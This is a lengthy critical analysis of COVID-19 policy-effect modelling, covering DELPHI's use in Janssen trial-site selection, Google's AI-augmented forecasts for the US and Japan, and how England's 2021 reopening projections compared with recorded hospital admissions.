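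*Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen* reports that the model identified hotspots with more than 90% accuracy, shortened the trial by six to eight weeks and allowed it to enrol 15,000 fewer people, a reduction of about a quarter. Janssen funded this work. The time saved is a counterfactual estimate that depends on how much infection there would have been at the sites Janssen would otherwise have chosen. A fair test would compare DELPHI's list with a much simpler one, such as the places with the highest infection rates in the summer. Park also notes that local investigators helped to select the sites, and that new variants had surfaced in South Africa and Brazil by the time the trials began. The variants may have raised case numbers there for reasons the model did not include.

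Even a perfect ranking of places would not validate the policy effects. South Africa can rank above France because it has more current infections or a higher fitted α, even if every pᵢ in the table is wrong. Janssen compared many places with large differences between them, but an official considering whether to reopen schools compares two policies in one place, and that comparison depends entirely on the difference between 41.7% and 59.0%.

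## Switching off one policy input: Google's forecasts for the United States and Japan

Unlike Li and colleagues, who fitted their model without policy data, Google used government measures as inputs to its model, along with weather, phone-location data, internet searches and many other data. In November 2020 it began publishing daily forecasts for American states and counties and Japanese prefectures, each reaching 28 days ahead. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) describes and tests the system. Simulating the end of a restriction means changing one input and leaving the others as they were, although several of them would have changed along with the restriction.

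### From inputs to a transmission rate

The core is an SEIR model with extra compartments for hospital patients, intensive care, ventilators and vaccination. It splits infectious people into those whom a test has detected and those whom no test has, and each group has its own transmission rate. A formula calculates both rates afresh for every day:

β = sigmoid(c + b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the recent value of one input, scaled between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. The constant c is the same everywhere, while the adjustment b varies by state or prefecture. The sigmoid function, which Qian and colleagues also used, keeps β between 0 and 1.

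Seven of the inputs to the model for American states are yes-or-no series for restrictions: school closures, limits on bars and restaurants, closure of non-essential businesses, limits on gatherings, limits on movement, mask rules and emergency declarations. The others include an index of how far people travel, temperature, snowfall, the share of tests that are positive, and recent cases and deaths. The Japanese model has one policy series, set to 1 while a prefecture is under a state of emergency, and six Google measures of where people spend their time. The county model has no policy series.

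All states share the same weights, so closing schools adds the same amount to the sum in Vermont as in Texas, whether or not restaurants are open. The team retrained the model daily to find the weights that best reproduced recorded cases, deaths and hospital data.

They also added a penalty that pushes the weight of every restriction towards zero or below, and the weight of mobility towards zero or above. This is sensible because governments impose restrictions when cases are rising, and without the penalty, the fitted weights might imply that closing schools spreads the virus. In *An ML-Based Framework for COVID-19 Epidemiology*, Google's own account of the work, Shor and Arik (2021) write that the simulations "reinforce the risk of prematurely relaxing" restrictions. But the penalty means that a simulated lifting will almost always increase infections, whatever the data contain, so the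 data mainly determine the size of the increase.

### What an override leaves unchanged

To forecast four weeks ahead, the model needs future values of its inputs. The team predicts each input from its own past values using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. These inputs include government policies, so the baseline forecast depends on predicted policy. For a counterfactual, the modeller replaces the predicted values of one input, for instance by setting school closure to 0 on all 28 days, and keeps the predictions for the others.

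A restriction works partly through those other inputs. When offices reopen, people travel more, and the mobility index should rise. Arık and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that school closures and rising deaths both affect later mobility. They left these links out because they had little data and feared that a more flexible method would fit chance patterns.

Suppose that closing workplaces blocks 25% of transmission. Reduced travel multiplies transmission by 0.83, and changes that travel data miss, such as colleagues no longer sharing a room, multiply it by 0.9. As in the worked example at the start, R is 0.9, there are 1,000 infections a day and a generation lasts five days.

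| What changes in the model when workplaces reopen | R | Infections a day after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they stay closed | 0.90 | 530 |
| The policy series only | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| The policy series and mobility | 1.20 | 2,990 |
| The policy series, mobility and people's caution as cases rise | 1.10 on average | 1,770 |

Overriding only the policy series gives 470 extra infections a day, less than a fifth of the 2,460 from reopening with behaviour otherwise unchanged.

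The last row matters because recent cases and deaths are also inputs, and the override doesn't change their predicted values either. If people become more careful as the epidemic grows, the simulation misses that. This can make it overstate the effect of lifting a restriction, while the missing travel can make it understate the effect. The missing travel probably matters more in the first few weeks, because people can change their movements at once while deaths take about three weeks to rise.

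Removing mobility from the model would create a different problem, because the model would then attribute to the policy the effects of every change in movement that happened around the same time, including voluntary changes, as in Imperial's model of Europe. Keeping mobility as an input helps to separate the effect of the law from that of voluntary caution, but the weight on the restriction then measures only the effect that remains after accounting for movement. To simulate a full repeal, the modeller also needs to estimate how much the restriction changes mobility, and override both the policy and mobility inputs.

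### How much of the effect mobility carries

*Further Supplementary Information*, a supplement to the study's preprint, includes runs that change only mobility. Cutting mobility by 90% for four weeks lowered the predicted number of exposed people (infected but not yet infectious) by 0.4% in Texas and 0.1% in New York. Imposing all the restrictions lowered it by 29% in Texas and 6% in New York.

Holding mobility fixed therefore makes very little difference in this version of the American model. But it is hard to believe that an almost complete halt to travel would leave infections unchanged. More likely, travel and restrictions changed together in 2020, and the fit happened to attribute their shared effect to the restrictions. This is the same identifiability problem as in the European studies, and a model retrained on slightly different data could divide that effect between them differently.

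Mobility seems to matter more in the Japanese model. Time spent at home ranked first among its changing inputs for the transmission rates, and the state of emergency ranked sixth. Japan's emergency also depended heavily on persuasion. In *Japan's Voluntary Lockdown*, Watanabe and Yabu (2020) distinguish two ways the government's policies kept people at home: people complied with its request to stay there, and its announcements made them more aware of the danger. Both effects would appear in the mobility data, so a simulation that ends the emergency but holds time at home fixed leaves out a good part of what ending it would do.

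### The forecast test

The team tested the forecasts prospectively, publishing each one before the outcome was known and scoring it four weeks later. The test ran for eight weeks, to 9 January 2021, with a forecast due every day. Software bugs and faulty data sources cost them 7 of the 56 American forecasts and 12 of the Japanese ones. Arık and colleagues report these average errors at 28 days:

| | United States | Average American state | Japan |
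|---|---|---|---|
| New deaths | 7.1% | 24.2% | 28.8% |
| New cases | 18.6% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| All deaths to date | 1.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| All cases to date | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

(The national figures for new deaths and cases are lower than the state averages partly because overestimates in some states cancel underestimates in others.)

For total deaths, the model had a smaller average error than 32 of the 33 others in a public collection of American forecasts, though the difference was statistically significant for only 13 of them. It did worse on cases. *Further Supplementary Information* compares it with a baseline that uses no information about restrictions and assumes new cases will stay at their latest level. The baseline had a smaller average error in total cases on eight of the nine dates.

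As with Qian and colleagues' model, accurate forecasts over a few weeks are weak evidence about policy effects. When the team replaced the calculated rates with constants, so that none of the inputs had an influence, the average error rose by 1.6 percentage points (±2.9) for total deaths and 2.2 points (±3.7) for total cases. Because both margins are larger than the increases, the test period can't establish that all the inputs together improved the forecasts, let alone that the weight on school closures was right.

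The model also changed during the test. The team added the penalty on the signs of the weights to the American state model on 23 December. They added it to the Japanese model on 8 January, the day before the study ended, so almost all the Japanese forecasts in the test came from a version without it.

### Giving the model the real policies

A policy-conditioned check helps show whether a forecast failed because of wrong guesses about its inputs or because of the model itself. The modeller goes back to an old forecast date, keeps the model as it was then, replaces those guesses with what governments and people actually did, and sees how much of the error disappears.

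The supplement gives the example of a motorcycle rally in Sturgis, South Dakota, which began on 7 August 2020. A forecast made two days earlier could not have accounted for the jump in travel. If the model works well, adding data on that travel should improve its forecast.

The team ran the check on six dates in 2020. Each figure in the table is the average percentage error with the real inputs divided by the error with the predicted ones, so a figure below 1 means the error was lower with the real inputs.

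| Forecast date | Total cases | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 22 May | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 16 July | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 7 September | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 28 September | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 19 October | 1.02 | 0.92 |

The forecasts improved on all but one date for cases (19 October) and all but one for deaths (7 September). The gains were largest in May, when the predictions of the inputs were worst. This is evidence that the inputs as a group carry useful information and that the model uses it in roughly the right way. The improvement was modest, though, since about three quarters of the error in May remained after the model had the right inputs.

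The check is much weaker evidence about the effect of a single restriction. The team replaced policies and mobility together, so travel followed the policies as it did in real life. A counterfactual changes only the policy series, and the check does not test this. A model in which school closures had no effect could pass if its mobility weight was about right. The supplement also does not specify whether the real inputs included recent cases and deaths. If they did, the model received some of the data it was meant to predict.

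A more useful version would run each old forecast twice, once with only the real policies and once with real mobility added. If the policies alone barely improved the forecast and adding mobility improved it a lot, the restrictions were working mainly through changes in mobility, and overriding a policy series alone would miss most of their effect. Even this comparison would not separate the effects of restrictions that began or ended together.

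The team also compared two similar states whose policies diverged. North Dakota required masks and restricted restaurants after 13 November 2020, while South Dakota did neither statewide. Over the next four weeks, confirmed cases grew more slowly in North Dakota. When the team gave each state the other's policies in the model, predicted cases rose in North Dakota and fell in South Dakota, as expected. But this was the most compelling pair they found, and because two rules changed at once, the comparison provides little evidence about either rule alone. Any model with negative weights on the two restrictions would have produced the same pattern, so only the size of the predicted changes could have counted against the model.

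### Testing on simulated epidemics

The team also tested the model on simulated epidemics. They fitted the model to real data and treated the fitted version as if it were the real world. They used it to simulate one epidemic under the actual policies and another under changed ones, such as reopened schools. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on only the first epidemic and used it to predict the second, whose course they already knew.

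On their main measure, the copy did almost as well under the changed policies as under the original ones, with errors that usually differed by less than 5%. But they point out that a model can score well on this measure because a policy has little effect. If reopening restaurants changes cases by 1%, a copy that ignores restaurants will be only slightly wrong.

Their other measure is more demanding. They calculated the correlation across states between the change in cases or deaths that the copy predicted and the change that occurred in the simulation. On the three dates tested, the correlations for cases were 0.53, 0.94 and 0.95 for school reopening, and 0.38, 0.72 and 0.85 for restaurant reopening. Across all scenarios, nine of the 36 correlations were below 0.6. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes, so a copy that underestimated every effect by half could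 still have a correlation of 1.

These are mixed results for a very easy test. The copy had the same equations as the simulated world, so only the estimation of the weights could go wrong, yet it often did poorly at identifying which states would be most affected. The test is useful for finding this kind of failure, which can arise when the data contain too few school closures to learn from.

This test can't detect errors in the model's equations, because the simulator uses the same equations. In the workplace example above, reopening leads to 2,990 infections a day, but the override predicts 1,000. If the simulator also holds mobility fixed, it too produces 1,000, and the wrong prediction is scored as correct. A fair test needs a simulator in which closing workplaces reduces travel and rising deaths make people careful.

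The more recent benchmark by Mu and colleagues partly does this, because it generates its epidemics with an agent-based model that differs from the methods it tests. In that benchmark, the method that predicted cases best was the worst at estimating the policy's effect, so it would be risky to treat Google's small errors on simulated cases as a sign that its estimates of policy effects are right.

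### School closures

School closures ranked first among the changing inputs for the two American transmission rates, while mask rules ranked 16th and 17th of 19. Arık and colleagues also found that closing schools reduced predicted infections more than any other restriction. In the Victorian model, by contrast, masks mattered most and school closures hardly mattered.

Neither ranking is secure. In Victoria, the small effect of schools came mainly from assumptions about contacts. In Google's model, the data determine the weights, but American states closed their schools within about two weeks of each other in March 2020, just as people were changing their behaviour in many other ways. The school series may therefore partly reflect everything that changed in that period. The yes-or-no series for masks misses the many people who wore them without a rule and those who ignored the rule.

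The simulations in *Further Supplementary Information* use a scale of restrictions from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The lowest level closes schools and declares an emergency but does not limit restaurants, businesses, gatherings or movement. The highest level also limits all four. In runs dated 1 March 2021 with slow vaccination, the lowest level reduced the number of exposed people in Texas by 18.5% after four weeks, compared with the baseline, and the highest by 21.5%. Taken literally, these results mean that moving from the highest level to the lowest, and so reopening nearly everything except schools, would add only about 4% to infections in Texas and, by the same calculation, 3% in Washington state and 6% in South Carolina.

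The result is very different in another set of runs in the same supplement, where the same step increases the number of people in the exposed compartment in California by 77%. But those runs have 7.1 million people in Florida exposed at once, a third of the state's population, and 3.6 million in Texas, where the runs from March have about 70,000. No data record how many people are in the exposed compartment at a given time, so fitting the model does little to keep the number realistic. Percentage changes in that number are a poor guide to the effect on hospitals, and the team would have done better to report changes in deaths or admissions for each restriction.

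### Ending Japan's state of emergency

The Japanese runs more closely resemble a real decision, because the government could end the state of emergency prefecture by prefecture. The table shows the predicted number of exposed people after four weeks with no vaccination drive. The last column converts the difference into a change in R, assuming five days per generation.

| Prefecture | Emergency in force | No emergency | Ratio | Implied rise in R |
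|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 5,652 | 9,853 | 1.7 | 10% |
| Hyogo | 4,453 | 11,840 | 2.7 | 19% |
| Okinawa | 2,262 | 3,838 | 1.7 | 10% |
| Hokkaido | 2,203 | 3,253 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Ibaraki | 791 | 3,210 | 4.1 | 28% |

The published percentages look different because the team compared each run with the baseline forecast, which includes the model's prediction of future policy. On that comparison, removing the emergency raises infections by 70% in Osaka and by 0% in Okinawa, where the baseline already had no emergency. An official needs to compare the two policies with each other, as in the table.

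The effect varies widely between prefectures, even though the emergency has the same weight in all of them. Some variation is inevitable, because the sigmoid turns the same change in the sum into different changes in β, and small differences in R compound over four weeks. None of the variation comes from differences in how prefectures applied the emergency. Arık and colleagues note that local authorities had wide leeway in interpreting the rules, but the input is a series of zeros and ones, which can't represent those differences.

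All these runs keep time spent at home on its predicted path. In Osaka, infections rise by about 70% even though people go out no more than they otherwise would have. The runs don't show whether this increase reflects things the mobility data miss, such as longer evenings in bars, or changes that merely coincided with earlier emergencies. The full effect of ending the emergency would be larger in the first case and might be smaller in the second.

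The article also reports that delaying all the restrictions by seven days "reduced predicted cases by 45%" in Japan, whereas its abstract describes delay as harmful. The corresponding American runs, in the preprint's supplement, support the abstract. In Texas, imposing every restriction immediately lowered the number of exposed people by 28.6% compared with the baseline, while imposing them a week later lowered it by 21.8%. In all five states listed, the delay left between 3% and 9% more people exposed than immediate action. The Japanese figure most likely means that restrictions imposed a week late still reduced cases by 45% compared with the baseline. It might instead mean that the delay removed 45% of the benefit, since in the American runs it removed between 24% and 40%.

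Arık and colleagues warn that the 95% intervals for the baseline and the counterfactual often overlap, and conclude that the direction of an effect is more certain than its size. They measure this uncertainty by training several copies of the model and comparing their predictions. The overlap matters less than it seems to, because a copy that predicts too many infections with the emergency will probably also predict too many without it. The difference between the two runs can therefore be fairly stable even when both totals are uncertain, so the relevant range is that of the difference, calculated within each copy. But the penalty on the weights almost guarantees that the copies predict the same direction of effect. Every copy also holds mobility fixed, so no interval based on the variation between copies can include the error from that assumption.

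## England's stepwise reopening in 2021: projections against hospital data

Google's modellers had to predict which restrictions each American state would impose or lift. In England in 2021 the policy was easier to predict, because in February the government published a timetable for ending its third national lockdown, and it kept to most of it. The timetable, which ministers called the roadmap, had four steps:

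| Step | Date in 2021 | What the government allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March | Schools reopen; from 29 March, six people or two households can meet outdoors |
| 2 | 12 April | Non-essential shops, hairdressers and outdoor tables at pubs and restaurants |
| 3 | 17 May | Indoor service at pubs and restaurants; six people or two households can meet indoors |
| 4 | 19 July (planned for 21 June) | No remaining legal limits on social contact |

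Modellers projected hospital admissions before each of the later steps, often many months ahead. Each step lifted several restrictions at once, so these projections apply to packages of measures rather than single rules. One team later compared all its 2021 projections with the data.

### From the models to ministers

Three academic teams, at the University of Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), supplied most of the projections. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the results reached ministers. The teams presented them on a Wednesday to SPI-M-O, the government's committee of epidemic modellers, and the next day they went to SAGE, its main scientific advisory group. The chief medical officer and the chief scientific adviser then briefed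 ministers, who announced their decision the following Monday, and the rules changed a week after that. For Step 4, Warwick used data up to 2 July, which were 17 days old when the rules changed.

The Imperial team's paper, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* (Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), lists the four tests the government had set for each step. Vaccination had to be going well, vaccines had to be keeping people out of hospital, infections must not threaten to overwhelm the health service, and new variants must not have changed the risks.

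The Delta variant, which began spreading in England in April, put the last two tests in doubt. By June it had displaced Alpha, the variant behind the winter wave. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 9 June, estimated that Delta's R was 40% to 80% higher than Alpha's. Every model run with Step 4 on 21 June produced a large new wave, though the wave could be much smaller or larger than earlier ones. The government postponed Step 4 by four weeks.

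### Precautionary behaviour as a fitted quantity

The Warwick model is an SEIR model with 21 age groups. It uses a single number, which the team calls precautionary behaviour, for everything people do that lowers transmission, rather than separate settings for pubs, shops or household visits. A value of 100% corresponds to a strict lockdown and 0% to life before the pandemic. Laws, voluntary caution, masks, testing and isolation all raise the number. The Warwick team kept re-estimating it from hospital admissions, occupied beds, deaths and test results, whereas the similar mitigation factor in the Illinois model stayed fixed.

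Keeling and colleagues set precautionary behaviour to whatever value makes the model match the data, after accounting for vaccines and variants. In London, the fitted values closely follow Google's data on visits to workplaces and stations. The match is looser in the North West. Keeling and colleagues suggest this is because fewer people there use public transport or because testing and masks had more effect.

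To simulate a step, the team lowers precautionary behaviour on the chosen date. At first they estimated the size of the drop from earlier periods with similar rules. In March they assumed that precautionary behaviour would fall to 75% of its early-March level at Step 2, 35% at Step 3 and 15% at Step 4. In June they put the Step 3 level at about 50%. By July, when pubs and restaurants had been serving customers indoors for seven weeks, they had enough data to estimate it and put it at 75% to 80%, which meant that people were still far more careful than the team had expected.

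That estimate also depends on how much summer weather reduces transmission. By default the model lowers transmission by 10% between February and August, but the team also tried 40%. With the larger reduction, people must already have been mixing almost normally to produce the infections seen in June, with precautionary behaviour at only 10% to 15%, so lifting the last restrictions could change very little. In those runs the summer wave was generally small, but a winter wave always followed. The hospital data fit either more caution with a small summer effect or less caution with a large one, and the danger of Step 4 in July is quite different in the two cases.

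### A sudden or a gradual return

In June the modellers assumed that contacts would jump on the day of Step 4. By the time of SPI-M-O's next summary, on 7 July, a survey had shown that adults' contacts had hardly changed since the spring, despite Step 3. The three teams now represented Step 4 differently:

- Warwick combined an immediate drop in precautionary behaviour on 19 July with a steady decline to zero, which ended between August 2021 and March 2022.
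- Imperial raised R excluding immunity in a single jump to 4.5, 5.5 or 7.0. The lowest value meant about 50% more contacts and the middle one about twice as many. In a separate run, the increase was gradual and reached 5.5 on 1 September.
- LSHTM raised people's movements to low, medium or high levels, using Google's data as the scale. It also reduced the protection that people got from testing, isolation and their own precautions.

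R excluding immunity is useful here because most people in England already had some protection. Warwick estimated that 33% of the population would still be susceptible to Delta on 19 July. If we ignore differences between age groups and the lower infectiousness of vaccinated people, R is then about a third of R excluding immunity, so infections grow if R excluding immunity is above about 3. In Warwick's scenarios, R excluding immunity started at 3.3 (an R of about 1.1) after a small change in behaviour and at 6.3 (an R of about 2.1) after an almost complete return to normal.

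### The July projections

Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2021), in *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity*, gave the government seven main scenarios and a worst case. They differ only in how people behave after 19 July:

| Drop in precautionary behaviour on 19 July | Mixing back to normal | Peak daily admissions (95% prediction interval) | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | After 7 months | 668 (530–951) | 11 August |
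| Small | 13 December | 672 (532–960) | 11 August |
| Small | 11 October | 713 (536–1,280) | 22 August |
| Medium | After 5 months | 948 (650–1,560) | 20 August |
| Large | 11 October | 1,680 (929–3,180) | 29 August |
| Small | 9 August | 1,850 (813–3,850) | 14 September |
| Nearly complete | 30 August | 2,490 (1,270–4,760) | 31 August |
| Complete | 19 July | 2,820 (1,430–5,370) | 30 August |

The same legal change could therefore lead to a peak of 668 or 2,490 admissions a day. The three lowest peaks differ so little because their scenarios all start with the same small drop, and admissions turn down before the scenarios diverge much. These scenarios also leave more people susceptible, so each leads to another wave in the winter or spring. With the return complete by 11 October, for example, admissions reach 611 a day in late December.

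The other teams found much the same sensitivity. LSHTM's *The projected effect of implementing roadmap Step 4 in England* (2021) projects 82,000 admissions between July and December if people give up a fifth of their self-protection and 160,000 if they give up four fifths. In the LSHTM model, self-protection cuts the risk per contact by about 25%, so giving up a fifth leaves a 20% reduction and giving up four fifths leaves 5%. The risk per contact is therefore 19% higher in the second case, which nearly doubles the projected admissions.

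Two figures unrelated to restrictions mattered about as much. One was how well vaccines prevent hospital admission. If a vaccine is 98% effective, two people are admitted for every 100 who would have been without it. At 94%, six are, which triples admissions among vaccinated people. If half of all patients are vaccinated when effectiveness is 98%, lowering it to 94% would double total admissions. Warwick's central values for two doses were 94% for AstraZeneca and 98% for Pfizer, while LSHTM used 90% for both.

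The other figure was vaccine uptake. The unvaccinated share of an age group is twice as large at 92% uptake as at 96%. Errors of this size were quite possible because nobody knew exactly how many people lived in England. By 1 July, the health service had given first doses to 1.98 million people aged 75 to 79, more than the official population estimate of 1.94 million for that age group. A separate register had 2.08 million, which implied 95% uptake. In Warwick's simulations, lowering past uptake by 10% raised the peak in admissions by 271%.

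### What the hospitals recorded

In June, Warwick's central projection, evidently with Step 4 on its original date, was a peak of 2,850 admissions a day (1,530–4,800). With Step 4 delayed to 19 July, the projected peak was 1,450 a day (764–2,640), on 24 July. Hospitals in England admitted 717 patients a day in the week beginning 26 July, according to NHS Providers' *A new and different wave* (2021). On 31 July they admitted 593, 19% fewer than a week earlier, as LBC reported in *Covid-19 hospital admissions in England may have peaked* (2021). The projection for the delayed step was roughly right about the date of the peak but about twice too high.

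The recorded figure is near the bottom of the range that Warwick projected in July. Admissions then stayed on a high plateau for about four months, whereas in the scenarios with the lowest peaks they fell away. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) puts the seven-day average at 643 a day at its low point on 25 November.

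SPI-M-O reviewed the July scenarios in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) of 8 September. Admissions in August had been within the range of some scenarios, but deaths and the number of patients in hospital had been lower than expected. Two of Warwick's scenarios matched admissions best. One assumed a small initial change in behaviour and a return to normal over three months, and the other assumed a medium change and a return over five months. Keeling and colleagues later estimated how people had actually behaved and found that a different scenario, the one with the slowest return to normal, came closest, so a good match on admissions was a poor way to determine the effect of Step 4.

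Imperial's published projections are a good match for admissions and deaths from 19 July to 16 September. Their baseline assumes that contacts rise gradually over 11 weeks, whereas the central scenarios that Imperial gave the government on 7 July assumed a sudden jump. Hindsight therefore probably explains some of the good match.

### Errors that cancelled

Warwick produced six sets of projections in 2021, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4a, 4b and 5. Keeling and colleagues went through them in order and compared each with admissions, occupied beds and deaths. The table summarises their findings for admissions:

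| Projections | What made them too high | What made them too low | Recorded admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 6 February | Too fast a return to normal mixing; vaccine protection too weak | No Delta; vaccination too fast | Well inside a wide 95% interval in the second half of the year |
| 2: 29 March | Too fast a return | No Delta | Inside the interval until late August |
| 3: 4 May | Too fast a return | No Delta | Above the median, but mostly inside the interval until September |
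| 4a: 8 June | Too fast a return; vaccine protection too weak | | Below the central projection; inside the interval for optimistic vaccine assumptions until September |
| 4b: 6 July | No surge in isolation | No football crowds | Mostly inside the combined range of all scenarios |
| 5: 12 October | | No further rise in October; no Omicron variant | Above most projections by the winter |

The March projections look the most impressive, even though they assumed a much faster return to normal than occurred and left out Delta, which turned out to be 67% more transmissible than Alpha. With the 10% seasonal effect that became Warwick's default, their median agreed very well with hospital admissions until the peak in July.

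The size of these errors shows why they cancelled. For life after Step 4, the March model had an R excluding immunity of 2.97, all of it from Alpha. For Delta to spread at that rate, people would have to be careful enough to hold Alpha to 2.97/1.67 = 1.78. This is almost exactly the value that the team had assumed for Step 2, when pubs could serve customers only outdoors. In the model, a less infectious virus in a fully reopened country spread about as fast as Delta would among people who behaved as if Step 2 were still in force. (The match isn't exact, because vaccines also protected less well against Delta.)

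The May projection erred in the other direction. The team again expected people to be less careful than they were, but Delta had a larger effect than this error, and admissions rose in late May and June while the median projection stayed flat. R was close to 1, so even a small error in it could change whether the model projected growth or decline.

The June model included Delta, which earlier models had left out, and its central projection was much too high. Leaving out Delta had offset an overestimate of mixing, so adding it made the projection less accurate. The team also assumed weak vaccine protection because early estimates against Delta were low. They could not yet measure the effect of Step 3 because Delta had spread at the same time.

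By October the projections were too low instead of too high. The team had fitted the model while admissions were falling, and it projected a continued decline, but admissions rose. On 3 November, SPI-M-O noted that admissions were close to the upper limits of the autumn scenarios from all three groups. Omicron, which no model could have included, arrived a few weeks later.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections gave "a reliable estimation of medium-term hospital admission trends" and were useful for policy. They attribute the largest uncertainties to vaccine protection against new variants and to human behaviour. They made no formal statistical comparison and asked only whether the projections were close enough to inform decisions.

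This standard is lenient, and the team was judging its own work. Many of the intervals are so wide that a projection could miss by a factor of two and still pass. The combined range for July is even wider because it covers every scenario, and the team warned that it was not a 95% interval. Daily admissions over one summer also provide little more than one independent test, because a projection that is right on one day will usually be right on the next.

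The cancelling errors are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know the effect of lifting restrictions. The March model projected about the right number of admissions but exaggerated how much each step would change behaviour. It would therefore have overstated the benefit of delaying Step 3, at least while Alpha was dominant. A stronger check would be to rerun the March model with Delta and the real vaccination rate added, in which case the assumed changes in behaviour would almost certainly not produce the right admissions.

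### The charge of pessimism

Critics had noticed the overestimate within weeks. On 1 July, the British website UnHerd pointed out that hospitals were admitting just over 250 patients a day, compared with more than 600 in the projections that had led the prime minister to delay Step 4. It published its interview with Mike Tildesley, one of the Warwick modellers, as *Govt modeller* (2021).

Tildesley largely accepted the criticism. He said that the groups had slightly underestimated the vaccines and overestimated how quickly people would return to their old habits. But he said that the vaccine figures had come from Public Health England and were the best available, and that the delay had probably been necessary to resolve the uncertainty. Asked whether the government should have gone ahead on 21 June, given what was known by July, he answered, "In hindsight, possibly".

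Postponing Step 4 can explain little of the gap between 250 and 600. As SPI-M-O noted in July, past infections determine admissions for the next two to three weeks, so opening on 21 June would hardly have affected admissions by 1 July. The models were wrong about how fast the epidemic was growing under the existing rules. Qian and colleagues' projection for Britain in 2020 and the DELPHI projection for Brazil had the same fault.

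Keeling and colleagues respond to the wider criticism that models were always too pessimistic. They write that their median projections were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that projections are "what if" scenarios, not forecasts. They also argue that modelling was easy for people who disliked the policy to criticise, because it was one of the few parts of the government's advice that the public could see.

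The record supports them on the first point, since the May and October projections were too low. But the June projections were the ones that changed the timetable, and the critics were right about those. Calling them scenarios is only a partial defence. All the June scenarios assumed that behaviour would change abruptly at Step 4, so even a wide range of results left out the gradual return that followed. Officials can also treat scenarios as forecasts. On the day of Step 4, the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said, "We do expect there to be over 1,000 people per day being hospitalised", according to the Jersey Evening Post.

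In September SPI-M-O acknowledged that the large outbreaks it had considered possible had not happened, and that people had not dropped their precautions as dramatically as some scenarios assumed.

### A counterfactual without Step 4

SPI-M-O's official *Medium-Term Projections* (2021), dated 14 July, seems to offer the baseline needed to estimate the effect of Step 4. It extends the trends in data up to 12 July and includes no future changes in policy or behaviour. SPI-M-O wrote that the projections should count as counterfactuals for what might have happened without Step 4 in England and a similar easing in Scotland.

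Subtracting such a projection from what happened gives an absurd answer. In early July, infections in England were growing by 3% to 7% a day. If cases had kept growing at that rate for two weeks after their peak on 15 July, they would have multiplied by between 1.5 and 2.6. Instead they halved. Taken at face value, the comparison means that ending the restrictions reduced cases by at least two thirds. (This extrapolation is cruder than the official projection, which covered hospital admissions and allowed for school holidays, but both extend a trend that was about to reverse.)

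Step 4, on 19 July, can't have caused the fall in cases, which began several days earlier. A comment that the Science Media Centre published in early August described that day's figures as the first in which any effect of Step 4 would have been obvious. By then cases had been falling for more than two weeks.

In its statement of 28 July, SPI-M-O gave four possible reasons for the fall and could not rule out any of them:

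- Schools had closed for the summer.
- The European football championship had ended, and with it the crowds in pubs and homes.
- The weather had been warm.
- Very many people were isolating after contact with a case, often because a phone app had alerted them. The press called this the "pingdemic".

The committee argued that growing immunity alone could not explain the fall, because it would have slowed the epidemic gradually and at different times in different places. Cases dropped suddenly and almost everywhere at once, and differences between local areas were at their lowest since the epidemic began. This uniformity also makes the four explanations hard to separate, since there were no regions where schools stayed open or the football continued. Data from Scotland help a little, although Scots had been watching the same tournament. School holidays there began in late June, and cases peaked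 on 30 June, then fell much as England's did later.

The projections also started from an abnormal baseline. Infections had risen sharply in early July, particularly among young men. Sonabend and colleagues now attribute this mainly to the Euro 2020 football tournament, but at the time they and the other groups advising the government thought it was a delayed effect of Step 3. A projection that extended the trend up to 12 July therefore treated a temporary surge as lasting. SPI-M-O warned on the web page for the July projections that projections are especially uncertain in periods of transition.

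Warwick's fitted precautionary behaviour can't separate the effect of Step 4 from other influences either. It fell steeply during the tournament and rose again in late July, so people appeared to become more careful just as the law stopped requiring it. Self-isolation accounts for much of that rise, and the number of people isolating depended on case numbers, which depended on the football. Without the tournament, there would have been fewer cases and fewer alerts in July. Keeling and colleagues cite this chain of effects as a reason to distrust any calculation that moves one step of the roadmap and holds everything else fixed.

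Contact surveys provide more direct evidence. On 6 August, the Welsh Government's Technical Advisory Cell noted in *Crynodeb o'r cyngor 6 Awst 2021* (2021) that the average number of contacts in the UK did not seem to have risen since 19 July. This suggests that Step 4 had little immediate effect on contacts, though the school holidays could have masked an increase among adults. In early September people still had far fewer contacts than before the pandemic. Many were still working from home although the government had stopped telling them to, and SPI-M-O agreed that this had done much to stop the epidemic growing.

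After reviewing all the steps, Keeling and colleagues found that people had responded much faster when the government imposed restrictions than when it lifted them. DELPHI's easing formula, which reverses a measure's whole effect on the day it ends, would have been badly wrong for England in 2021.

### What the four-week delay achieved

Before the decision, SPI-M-O's modelling suggested that a four-week delay would reduce the peak in admissions by a third to a half. Both Warwick and Imperial later repeated the comparison with better data:

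| Model | Peak with Step 4 on 21 June | Peak with Step 4 on 19 July | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick, sudden return to near-normal mixing | 4,170 (2,430–7,360) | 2,540 (1,290–4,950) | 39% |
| Imperial, return over 11 weeks | 3,900 (1,500–5,700) | 1,400 (700–1,700) | 64% |

In the models, the delay helped mainly because it gave the health service time to deliver another 2.8 million first doses and 3.8 million second doses, and because it moved the reopening close to the school holidays, when children have fewer contacts. In June 2021, Panovska-Griffiths, Swallow and colleagues used a model that simulates individual people and also found that waiting a month would greatly reduce the new wave but not prevent it (*Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, 2022).

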